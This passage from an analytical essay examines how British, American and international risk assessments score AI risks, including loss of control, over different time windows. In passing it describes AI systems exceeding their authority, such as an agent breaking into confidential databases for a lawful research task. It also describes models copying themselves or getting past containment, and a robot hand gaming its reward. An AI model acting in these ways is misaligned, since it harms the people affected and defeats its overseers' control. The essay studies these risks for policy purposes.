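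A fairer test is to compare the results with the probabilities that officials gave. Seven of the eight testable judgements use terms from the official scale, with four calling an event unlikely and three calling one highly likely. If each term is taken to mean the midpoint of its range, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect to be right in about five of the seven cases. Officials were right in six. These results show no sign of overconfidence, though seven cases could reveal only severe overconfidence.

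The record suggests that two-year forecasts can be useful even though AI changes quickly. Officials correctly expected existing methods to remain dominant, and in May 2025 they identified the discovery of software flaws as the area to watch. Organisations that acted on that judgement had about a year to speed up their security updates. Officials made no forecasts over five years, so the record can't show how reliable those would be. It is also almost entirely about cyber security, where the NCSC has unusually good intelligence and sees hundreds of incidents a year. Officials assessing AI's effect on biological attacks have far less information.

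A forecaster can also have a good score and still make the error that matters most. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in exactly ten years, and an office publishes a new two-year forecast every 18 months. If it calls the capability unlikely each time, it will be right in six of its seven forecasts, or 86%, without ever having given a warning. It is more useful to check whether the stated probability rises as the event approaches. The probability given for automated hacking did not rise. The government called full automation unlikely in 2023, and the NCSC called it unlikely again in May 2025, less than a year before a model took over the first test network. The two questions were slightly different, and the second window ran further into the future. But "unlikely" meant a 25 to 35% probability in both documents, so a reader who compared them would have seen no indication that the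 danger was getting closer.

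## Whether a short window rules out transformative AI

When officials call automated hacking "unlikely" in edition after edition, they have at least considered it. Critics of the British system have made a more basic complaint, that a short assessment window stops officials from considering some risks at all. Applied to transformative AI, the complaint is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

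1. An assessment counts only events that could happen within its window.
2. Transformative AI lies beyond the window.
3. So the assessment cannot register transformative AI, however much harm it might do.

If the argument is right, officials could do careful work and still miss a very large risk, because their method rules it out in advance. The argument's weak point is its second premise. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, or whether it will, so an assessor has to work with a range of possible dates, some of which may fall inside even a short window.

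### Who has made the argument

Sam Hilton, Toby Ord and Haydn Belfield, then researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this complaint most clearly in evidence to a parliamentary inquiry during the Covid-19 pandemic. They wrote that the NSRA "actively excludes future risks" because it looked only two years ahead. Officials would leave out a risk that was very unlikely to occur in those two years but likely to occur afterwards. This version allows for uncertain dates, so it is more careful than the simpler argument above.

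In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton repeated the point to the Lords committee on extreme risks and gave new technologies as an example. He also pointed to disinformation, a long-running trend that entered the public register only in 2020, after it had led to attacks on 5G equipment. He accepted that a short window can be useful for risks that change quickly, and that other government documents looked further ahead, but he objected that two years could not capture the full range of risks.

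*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) warned in its chapter on risk management that the NSRA tended to exclude future and low-probability risks. Its chapter on AI cited a survey of hundreds of scientists, whose median date for general human-level AI was 2040. That date was about 17 years after the end of the two-year window. However, the AI chapter also warned that widespread use of the systems of 2021 could lead to or contribute to extreme risks, so some of the danger was already inside the window.

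Defenders of short windows, such as Roger Hargreaves, have mostly talked about what emergency planners need. In a January 2023 House of Lords debate, the minister replying for the government said that outside experts had challenged the new classified assessment extensively and made it more robust. Such challenge can improve how risks are scored within a window, but it doesn't change the window's length.

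*Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, pointed out that the government had affirmed in its first National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AI seriously. In 2022 the government also moved to a five-year window for non-malicious risks. This weakened the complaint that a short window rules out transformative AI, though only for accidents and not for attacks.

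### A worked example from 2021

A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how much the argument depends on the forecast. Suppose that in 2021 two assessors both think transformative AI is as likely to arrive before 2045 as after.

The first assessor thinks the annual chance is constant, perhaps because a single unpredictable discovery could come at any time. With a median 24 years away, the chance of arrival within *n* years is

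1 − 2^(−*n* ÷ 24)

which gives 5.6% for a two-year window. On the official scale that is a score of 4, the second-highest band.

The second assessor thinks researchers have to complete a long series of steps that each take time. This assessor's forecast is a bell curve centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of six years. The two-year window ends almost 3.7 standard deviations before the centre, so the chance of arrival within it is about 0.01%, which scores 1.

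The two assessors agree on the median date, but the first gives a probability about 600 times as high as the second. Only the second assessor would miss transformative AI because of the short window. A five-year window would barely have helped, since the second assessor's probability rises only to 0.07%. Over the 15 years that the Lords committee wanted for some risks, it would have been about 7%, which scores 4.

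The NSRA scores disasters, though, and the arrival of a technology is not in itself a disaster. Suppose both assessors put the chance of catastrophe at 5% if transformative AI arrives, and assume the catastrophe would follow at once. The table gives the results, with the official score in brackets. It also gives results for a median only four years away, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year to keep the spread in the same proportion to the median's distance.

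| Illustrative forecast | Arrival in 2 years | Arrival in 5 years | Catastrophe in 2 years | Catastrophe in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median 24 years away, constant risk | 5.6% (4) | 13% (4) | 0.28% (2) | 0.67% (2) |
| Median 24 years away, bell curve | 0.01% (1) | 0.07% (1) | 0.0005% (1) | 0.004% (1) |
| Median 4 years away, constant risk | 29% (5) | 58% (5) | 1.5% (3) | 2.9% (3) |
| Median 4 years away, bell curve | 2.3% (3) | 84% (5) | 0.11% (1) | 4.2% (3) |

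A risk that scores 1 stays on the list. The older guide drops a risk only if its chance of happening in the next year is below 1 in 100,000. The second assessor's 2021 figure for an AI catastrophe in the next year was about 1 in 630,000, so officials following that guide would have left it out. The first assessor's figure was about 1 in 700, which would have kept it on the list.

The length of the window matters most in the bottom row, where the likeliest dates are three to five years ahead. A two-year window excludes almost all of those dates, while a five-year window includes most of them. A two-year delay between arrival and catastrophe would reduce the 4.2% in the last column to 0.8%, a score of 2.

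Repeated assessments weaken the exclusion argument further. If the second assessor kept the same forecast and AI had still not arrived, the two-year chance of arrival would score 3 by 2031 and 4 by 2036, nine years before the median date. A short window therefore only delays the warning, as long as officials keep rescoring the risk.

If transformative AI had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe once it arrived, the likelihood of catastrophe could never exceed 5%, even if arrival were certain. No choice of window could therefore raise it past the boundary between likelihood scores 3 and 4. The impact scale makes this worse because it stops at 1,000 deaths. Hilton calculated that Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8 for deaths if the scale had continued in the same steps. A 0.5% chance of a million deaths means 5,000 expected deaths and a 10% chance of 2,000 deaths means 200, but both get the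 maximum impact score on the official grid, and the second gets a higher likelihood score.

The 5% is an assumption, and experts disagree widely about it. In *Three lines of defence*, Ord gave a rough personal estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years. This combines the chance that such AI arrives with the chance that it then destroys humanity's future. Spread evenly over the century, the estimate comes to about 0.1% a year, which is a hundred times the listing threshold and scores 2 over either window. Ord is one of the main proponents of the exclusion argument, yet officials could have scored the risk he estimated, unless he thought nearly all of it lay in later decades.

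Assessors could replace the assumption with evidence by asking forecasters how likely harm is under particular rates of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that did this for many of its questions. Comparing the answers gives a partial estimate of how much risk rapid progress adds, which an assessor needs for the multiplication.

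### How arrival forecasts have changed

Since 2021, some forecasters have moved from roughly the top half of the table to the bottom half. But forecasters define the milestone in different ways. *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on cyber security by the Australian charity Good Ancestors, explains that artificial general intelligence (AGI) often means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Weaker definitions cover only mental work, while stronger ones also include physical work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society, so it could arrive later than AGI under any of these definitions.

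| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2021 | Hundreds of scientists, cited by Ord and colleagues | General human-level intelligence | Median of 2040 |
| August 2025 | Metaculus, a forecasting platform, cited by Good Ancestors | "Weakly general" AI | By about 2028 |
| 2025 | Anthropic, cited by Good Ancestors | AGI | 2026 at the earliest, more likely 2027 |
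| August 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |

The second row shows how easily different definitions of advanced AI can be confused. Good Ancestors wrote that forecasters expected AI with human-like cognitive abilities during the current term of the Australian government, but its footnote refers to a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which is a less demanding standard.

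The last two rows come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Their Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They brought their dates forward after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had about doubled in pace, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They reckoned this put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario several of them had helped write.

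These forecasts deserve some caution. The forecasters published quickly, warned that their modelling might contain errors and assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down by much. Kokotajlo's own estimate had changed considerably in three months. The forecasts come from a few people who already expected fast progress and from an AI company with a commercial interest in the subject, so they can't replace a broad survey.

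Even so, assessors can no longer safely assume that transformative AI lies outside a five-year window. The July 2026 register's window ends in mid-2031. If the new milestone arrived at the end of 2027, its effects on society would have about three and a half years to develop within that window. An official who gave that sequence only a one in five chance would score the arrival of transformative AI at 4 for likelihood. The two-year window ends in mid-2028, which would leave only about seven months for those effects to develop, so the argument that a short window rules out transformative AI still has some force there.

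### Filing AI as a chronic risk

If the arrival of transformative AI within five years is plausible enough to score, the window doesn't explain why the public register has no entry for it. One explanation is how the government classifies AI.

The minister Dan Jarvis relied on this filing in February 2026 when answering the question about loss-of-control scenarios. In his full answer on Parallel Parliament, he said the government reviews the National Risk Register to make sure it has "the most appropriate scenarios to inform emergency preparedness". He also described the Chronic Risks Analysis, which covers AI, as an assessment of medium to long-term challenges. The science department's register, which includes loss of control, covers AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society.

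Jarvis gave no probability and did not mention a window. Doubling the window from five years to ten would not affect a risk that officials have put on a list with no likelihood scores. This kind of exclusion is harder to correct than a low score, which a new forecast can raise, because someone would first have to argue that part of the subject belongs on another list.

There is a good case for keeping AI on the government's list of chronic risks while adding a loss-of-control scenario to the acute list, just as the government lists climate change as chronic and severe weather as acute. Gradual job losses and a slow decline in trust are chronic risks. But Good Ancestors defines loss of control as a scenario in which an AI company loses control of a model because the model copies itself, improves itself or gets past the measures meant to contain it. That would be a discrete event, so it could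 count as an acute risk.

Jarvis's phrase about appropriate scenarios also suggests that officials choose scenarios partly for their usefulness to planners. The evidence from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute includes an example from pandemic planning. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson recalled that officials had considered a bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those infected. They thought it was a true worst case but "almost unpreparable for", so they used the milder example of Spanish flu, which the health service could reasonably plan for. If officials choose AI scenarios in the same way, they will prefer a cyber attack on a water company to a loss of control over AI, even if they think both are equally likely.

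### Scoring an event with no attacker and no precedent

A loss-of-control scenario on the acute list would still need a likelihood score, and neither of the two British methods fits it well.

The method for assessing attacks depends on judging the attacker's intent. Good Ancestors argues that existing cyber security frameworks assume human adversaries with human capabilities and motives. Its submission describes a user who asks an AI agent for market research, which the agent obtains by breaking into confidential databases. The user wanted something lawful, and the agent does not belong to a hostile group whose aims an intelligence officer could study. An assessor who began with intent might find no hostile intent and score the event too low.

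Officials could treat the same event as an accident, which would also give it the longer window. But they usually estimate the likelihood of accidents from past events, and there has never been a large loss of control. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues point out in *Written evidence (RSK0063)* that existential catastrophes are by definition unprecedented in human history. The record is also biased for disasters that would leave no one to record them, because observers will never find one in their own history, however likely it was. Researchers call this gap an "anthropic shadow".

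Past data can mislead even when plenty of it exists. According to Hilton, officials added volcanic ash to the national assessment only in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s suggested that such an event was highly probable. A new technology may have no such historical record.

Hilton also objected to how the listing threshold treats uncertainty. Assessors have to estimate whether a risk is above or below 1 in 100,000, and for a novel risk that estimate may be little more than a guess. Suppose an assessor's best guess is 1 in 200,000, but the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher, at 1 in 2,000. The risk would be left off the list because its central estimate falls below the threshold. It would be safer to list any risk whose plausible range crosses the threshold and to mark the score as uncertain.

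The usual alternative to past data is structured expert judgement. Avin and colleagues describe using a method in which experts investigate a question, discuss it, make estimates and then combine their estimates. The British process already relies on expert judgement for solar storms and attacks, so using it for AI would mostly mean applying an existing method to a new subject.

### The Australian trial of the British method

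In August 2025, the charity Good Ancestors published a trial of this kind. Australia has no national risk assessment, so the researchers applied the British method to AI there. They surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. According to the study's press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the experts came from leading universities, law firms and AI companies.

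For each of five threats, the experts estimated the chance of at least moderate harm (roughly nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million in costs) in Australia within five years. They also rated how severe the harm would be if the threat occurred, using the same bands for deaths as the UK, and judged whether the government's existing measures were adequate. The table gives the results from Good Ancestors. "Significant" harm starts at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and "catastrophic" harm means more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or more than A$20 billion.

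| Threat | Experts who put moderate harm at 55% or more | Experts who expected significant harm or worse | Experts who expected catastrophic harm | Experts who found existing measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents make mistakes or invent results | 71% | 48% | Not given | 78% |
| AI agents exceed their authority | 47% | 43% | 9% | 80% |
| People misuse models whose safeguards they can remove | 52% | 67% | 17% | 86% |
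| AI gives people dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 42% | 84% |
| Developers lose control of an AI system | 18% | 74% | 54% | 93% |

The experts' rankings of the risks by likelihood and by severity were nearly opposite. They thought unreliable agents were the most likely to cause harm, but more than half of them expected catastrophe if developers lost control.

In The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), two of the researchers put the overall likelihood of loss of control at 10 to 20% over five years, and of dangerous capabilities at 40 to 50%. These would score 4 and 5 for likelihood on the British scale. The median expert rated the impact of losing control as catastrophic, which corresponds to the top British impact score. The researchers considered loss of control comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequences.

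That comparison mixes two scenarios. The 10 to 20% is the chance of at least moderate harm, which starts at about nine deaths, while the catastrophic rating is the severity the experts expected if control were lost. The British method scores the likelihood and impact of the same reasonable worst-case scenario. If half of the harmful cases were catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe would be 5 to 10%, which still scores 4. If a fifth were, the chance would be 2 to 4%, which scores 3. The study also gives some harms as yearly totals, whereas the British scale measures the harm from one event.

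People already worried about AI may also have been more willing to respond, because Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI Act and helps to organise Australians for AI Safety. The experts disagreed considerably. About a dozen of the 64 thought that a loss of control would more likely than not cause at least moderate harm within five years, although the overall estimate was only 10 to 20%. A government repeating the exercise would want to include sceptics among the experts and have a separate panel challenge the scores.

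Despite these flaws, the trial is useful evidence against the strong form of the exclusion argument. Sixty-four people scored loss of control using a five-year window and a close copy of the British scales, and the result was well above the lowest band. The risk would fall below the listing threshold only if the scores were hundreds of times too high.

### A larger survey of the next five years

A later, larger survey asked similar questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. The researchers ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions each round and can revise their answers after seeing what others think.

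The question, which MIT FutureTech reproduces, covered 2025 to 2030 and assumed that governments and companies carried on as they were. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average they gave catastrophic harm at least a 10% chance for 18 of the 24 risks. *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), by Michael Noetel and colleagues at the University of Queensland, compared this with nuclear power and aviation, where such levels of risk would be intolerable.

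The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it stayed above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five, including dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyber attacks. If officials accepted these estimates and the survey's definition of catastrophe, all 24 risks would score at least 4.

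The numbers are probably too high to use directly. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The risks overlap, so the combined figure should be lower, but the calculation suggests that combining the answers would give an alarming total that few of the experts may have intended. The format may also have raised the answers. Someone who had no idea and divided the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, and a few very worried experts can raise an average substantially.

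The survey isn't fully independent confirmation of the Australian trial either, because MIT FutureTech researchers contributed to both. But its answers would have to be at least 25 times too high for a risk it puts at 5% to belong in the lowest British band. Experts who consider AI catastrophe over a five-year period think it could happen before the 2040s.

### Warnings that come too late

An official could classify AI correctly and score its risk accurately, yet still leave the government too little time to respond if a response takes longer to prepare than the notice the assessment window provides.

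Take the most favourable case, in which officials know exactly when an event will happen and publish a warning as soon as it falls inside their window. The notice they can give is

longest notice = window − production lag

shortest notice = window − production lag − revision cycle

Readers get the shortest notice when the event falls just beyond one edition's window, because they then have to wait for the next edition. With the 10-month lag and 18-month cycle used earlier, a five-year window gives between 32 and 50 months' notice. A two-year window gives at most 14 months, and at worst the warning comes four months after the event.

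Hilton raised this problem for floods and wildfires, where preparation can take years of planning and building. It could be just as serious for AI if the response involves passing a new law, reaching an international agreement or replacing the computer systems in essential services. If a response took three years, the longest notice from a five-year window would be enough, but the shortest would not.

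For some AI risks, governments have to act well before any harm occurs. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, and nobody can recall or repair those files afterwards, so a rule about releasing such models has to be in force before the release. Good Ancestors cites research in which models obeyed fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests with their safeguards in place and about 95% once the researchers had removed them. If the rule took three years to write and pass, and the first serious attack came 18 months after the release, the government would have to start work 54 months before the attack. A five-year window would include the attack at that point, but the British system assesses attacks over only two years.

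Political attention tends to come late as well. Civil servants told researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute that decision-makers would not engage unless analysts could show that something concrete was coming. An early warning about a new technology is rarely concrete. Almost 50 years ago, David Collingridge, an English scholar of technology, described a dilemma in which governments can easily change the rules while they can't yet see the need, but find change slow and expensive by the time they can. The ADM+S Centre's *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* applies this dilemma to AI.

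A late warning still has some value, because organisations can train and rehearse within months. Governments can also do some of the slow work before they know whether they will need it. Hilton praises the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which officials designed to work with different rates of sea level rise. A comparable plan for AI might include draft legislation and agreed emergency powers, so that governments with 14 months' notice would have only the last steps left to take.

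## Assessments that look decades ahead

A longer assessment window would give governments more notice of a disaster and would include the arrival of transformative AI even on the slower forecasts. Officials in Britain and the United States have tried looking decades ahead, but they rarely revise these assessments and have paused or abandoned some of the work.

### How the Chronic Risks Analysis works

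The UK government published its Chronic Risks Analysis on 8 July 2025 and calls it the first British assessment designed specifically for medium and long-term risks. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science chose its 26 risks after consulting departments and outside experts. One of them, end-to-end encryption, has no chapter because officials were still reviewing their analysis of it.

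For each risk, officials gathered evidence from published research and asked departments and academics to challenge it. To describe possible futures, they used existing government scenarios and held workshops on subjects that had none. They then mapped how the risks affect one another.

The risks have no likelihood scores, and the nearest thing to a ranking is a count of these connections. Threats from hostile states have the most, including direct effects on 11 acute risks. The count helps a department find measures that would ease several problems at once. It can't show which risk would do the most harm, because the map records whether one risk worsens or reduces another but not by how much.

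The document also includes a workshop exercise for businesses and other organisations. A team picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which those risks combine. In the UK government's example, AI-designed ransomware makes cyber attacks more frequent and severe, and firms can't find enough skilled staff to defend themselves. The team follows one scenario from a year ahead to 20 years and beyond, then decides what to change, continue or close down.

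### What the analysis covers on AI

The AI chapter focuses on frontier AI and divides the future into "short-term trajectories" and "longer-term uncertainties", without giving dates for either. Officials thought that, in the short term, disinformation could reduce trust in government and the media, and open-source models could help less skilled attackers. For the longer term, they asked how many jobs AI would displace and whether countries would enter an AI arms race.

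The chapter doesn't discuss loss of control. A long time horizon allows an assessment to cover a risk, but officials still have to decide to include it.

Some of the evidence was already old. The chapter states that the computing power used to train AI models is "currently" doubling every three to four months, but the source is a 2023 review. The chapter's main sources on AI capabilities date from 2020 and 2023, although it cites several policy documents from 2025. In the chapter on skills, officials suggest that software engineers might, in the longer term, retrain as "AI Prompt Engineers", a job that employers were already advertising in 2023.

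Ministers call the analysis a "snapshot in time" and plan to publish another "before the end of this Parliament". The current Parliament can last until July 2029, so the next analysis may be four years away. Even at METR's slower doubling time of seven months, AI task time horizons would grow more than 100-fold in that period.

Many of the chapter's warnings, such as the warning that AI can help attackers, are so general that they will probably still be true in 2029. But a water company needs to know which attacks have become practical and how much skill they now require, and that information goes out of date much faster.

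### A 30-year window in American law

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year of that date and every ten years afterwards. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years.

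The original bill before the U.S. Congress asked for only one report. The final law improves on that by requiring more than one, but the next isn't due until December 2033.

The first assessment was due in December 2023. RAND, which carried out the study, announced its publication on 31 October 2024, about ten months late, in the newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) describes it as the first assessment under the Act.

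*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified research on six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It examines each on the same points, including how the hazard could cause a catastrophe, how good the evidence is and whether the risk will change in the next decade. Besides deaths, it considers damage to ecosystems, social instability and the loss of human capabilities such as health.

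Although the law asks for likelihoods, the assessment gives figures only where the evidence was considered good enough. It puts the annual chance of a supervolcanic eruption at 6.7 in 100,000, or about 0.2% over 30 years. It gives no estimate of its own for AI, on the grounds that little evidence existed and that even a structured survey of experts would probably fall short for such a new risk. According to the assessment, comparing such different hazards by probability would also hide more than it revealed.

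### RAND's view of AI

Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, either because attackers use it or because it fails in systems that people rely on. In one of their examples of failure, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball by having a human observer reward each success. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grab, so it earned the reward. Willis and colleagues worried about similar failures in systems that run power grids or advise on nuclear weapons.

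They found "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover could happen in the next 30 years. Their footnote for this claim cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether the sudden new abilities of language models are a mirage. Neither is a forecast of AI progress over 30 years.

The report also calls the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", a term it uses when experts don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how probable the outcomes are or how to value them. With uncertainty that great, a lack of compelling evidence for a takeover is only weak evidence against one. An official could easily read the sentence as a finding that the risk is negligible until the 2050s, but the report itself mentions a study in which 80 people, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%.

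Other parts of the chapter quickly became outdated. In 2024 it described existing AI systems as "narrow", with outputs relevant to a single kind of mental task, though it also discussed language models with more general uses. In 2026 a single model, GPT-6 Astra, led Epoch AI's mathematics scores and broke into a hardened simulated company network. The next report is not due for another seven years.

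They also judged planning for response and recovery "not applicable" to AI, because nobody could say how a catastrophe would unfold. This doesn't follow. The same law requires a strategy for meeting people's basic needs if much of the country's critical infrastructure is destroyed or goes offline for a long time. Officials could do much of that work by planning for consequences that many disasters share, as British officials do.

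RAND researchers have continued to study AI catastrophes outside the ten-year cycle. One of them argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would be harder to bring about than many people believe. That may be right, but 1,000 deaths are enough to earn the top British impact score. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, March 2026) reports on a survey of 24 American experts about which laws and policies would best reduce the probability of a catastrophe, including one from loss of control. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (July 2026) argued that resilience and risk management should be central to national AI strategy. These studies may help officials, but they don't revise the 2024 assessment.

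### Two long-range projects that stopped

In July 2022, the UK government began a foresight project on how long-term trends up to 2050 might interact with some of the acute risks in the NSRA. According to the UK Government's *Resilience to long-term trends and transitions to 2050* (2022), officials paused the project while the government set up a separate process for chronic risks. In that notice, last updated in February 2024, the government promised interim results "in the near future".

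The American *Global Trends* series lasted much longer. It began in 1997, with a new edition every four or five years that looked 15 to 20 years ahead, according to *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. The last edition, published in 2021, set out five scenarios for 2040. According to the blog post *ODNI's Future Scenarios* (2025), three of them centre on rivalry between the United States and China, and the other two on a breakdown of globalisation. None of the five was mainly about AI.

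No further edition is likely soon. On 20 August 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, announced a reorganisation that it said would shrink the office by more than 40% (ODNI, 2025). As part of it, the director, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the series. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the office would go from nearly 2,000 employees in February to about 1,300.

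The group had drafted a 2025 edition. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* states that the draft broke professional standards of analysis and promoted a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports a different explanation from former officials, who said the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Outsiders can't judge the draft without seeing it. Under either account, publishing a report that looks 20 years ahead requires the approval of the administration in office when it is due.

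### Window length and revision speed

| Assessment | Assessment window | Revision cycle | Likelihoods | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic Risks Analysis | No end date; the exercise goes beyond 20 years | Up to 4 years | None | July 2025 |
| Assessment under the 2022 Act | 30 years | 10 years | For some hazards, but not AI | October 2024 |
| UK trends project | To 2050 | Not stated | Not stated | Paused |
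| *Global Trends* | 15 to 20 years | 4 to 5 years | Scenarios in the last edition | 2021; authors' group abolished |

Many current forecasts place transformative AI within all four windows, but the revision cycles are much too slow for AI. A ten-year cycle is reasonable for supervolcanoes, since the geological record will change little by 2033. Congress applied the same interval to AI, even though a description of current systems can be wrong within a year.

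Assessments with long windows also barely reflect a change in expected timing, even when that change matters a great deal to planners. Suppose an assessor thinks transformative AI is about 20 years away, then revises the estimate to about five years after seeing new results. The table represents these estimates as bell curves with standard deviations of five years and 15 months, which keeps the spread proportional to the expected time remaining.

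| Illustrative forecast | Arrival within 5 years | Arrival within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Median 20 years away | 0.1% | 98% |
| Median 5 years away | 50% | Over 99% |

The 30-year figure hardly changes, while the five-year figure rises from the lowest British likelihood score to the highest. A government that published only the 30-year figure would appear to have learned almost nothing. It would be better to publish the chance of the same event over five, ten and 30 years. The American law partly does this, since it requires a ten-year forecast of the trend alongside the 30-year estimates.

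Officials can look decades ahead and still update their assessments often. The RAND report had 19 authors, and its project list assigns only two of them to AI. Updating the AI chapter every year would take far less work than repeating the whole study. The law doesn't forbid this, and it calls for each report to include proposals for better ways of assessing these risks "on an ongoing basis".

### Guesswork and planning

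Many officials would object that an estimate for 2050 is guesswork, and that making one takes time away from emergencies that planners can do something about. ODNI's fact sheet applies this reasoning to research. Gabbard told the intelligence agencies' research arm to work on near-term problems rather than "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant".

The charge of guesswork has some support. Willis and colleagues cite surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect on humanity. The median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, although AI had changed enormously in between. The respondents may have been expressing a general attitude that new evidence did little to change, or they may have expected advanced AI sooner but saw no reason to revise their view of the outcome. In either case, the 5% figure is not a sound basis for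 a detailed budget.

The evidence that long-term assessments crowd out work on immediate risks is weaker. The Chronic Risks Analysis supplements the National Risk Register, and two researchers on an AI chapter would cost a national government little. Ministers have less attention to spare, however, and a long list of distant dangers could distract them from the next flood. Willis and colleagues recommend favouring measures that help with both immediate and distant risks, such as stronger emergency services and more resilient communities.

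They also argue that planners can prepare without precise probabilities. Officials would test a set of measures against a wide range of scenarios, change whatever failed, and test again. British departments can do something similar with the scenarios for 2030. The aim is a plan that performs tolerably in many futures, even if another plan would do better in any one of them.

Suppose a government is deciding how to protect its water systems from AI-driven attacks. The table gives invented totals for the cost of preparation and the damage from attacks, in billions of pounds.

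| Plan | AI progress stalls | AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Install backup controls that staff can work by hand | 3 | 40 |
| Rebuild every control system | 25 | 30 |

The backup controls have the lowest expected cost if the chance of rapid progress is between about 5% and 69%, although they are not the cheapest choice in either future. A minister who believes only that rapid progress is neither very unlikely nor very likely can therefore choose them with some confidence, and an expert who puts the chance at 20% could support the same plan as one who puts it at 60%. The method still needs a rough probability, since someone who put the chance at 1% would do nothing.

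The results depend on which scenarios officials include. The UK government encourages teams in its workshop guidance to consider improbable events, but also advises them to steer the discussion back if it becomes too utopian or dystopian. A government that follows this advice when testing its emergency plans could exclude the scenarios most likely to make them fail, though the advice is sensible for a business planning its workforce.

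## AI risk reviews repeated within months

A government that tests its plans against possible futures also needs to know what AI can do now. Several groups review AI risks at least once a year. The European Union and California have also set rules under which developers report to officials every few months.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific assessment of general-purpose AI. The resulting report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, first came out in January 2025. The second edition followed on 3 February 2026, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026).

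According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people has full control over its text. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research centre in Montreal, run the secretariat.

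Even with so many reviewers, the 2026 edition was published about two months after its evidence cutoff of December 2025, compared with about ten months for the British risk register of 2023. This is partly because the writers summarise existing research and don't have to agree scenarios or scores with government departments. They also narrowed the second edition to risks from the most advanced systems, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

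With a two-month lag and a yearly revision cycle, readers use evidence that is eight months old on average and up to 14 months old. At the late-2026 doubling time of 3.6 months, AI task time horizons would grow about 15-fold in 14 months, compared with 220-fold for a document with a ten-month lag and an 18-month cycle.

The report also covers possible progress up to 2030, using capability forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to faster progress. It therefore looks about five years ahead and is revised every year, whereas the American assessment of global catastrophic risk looks 30 years ahead but is due only once a decade.

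The report's findings are not binding, and it makes no policy recommendations. It is meant to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma", which resembles Collingridge's dilemma. Rules made early may not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### What the Key Updates changed

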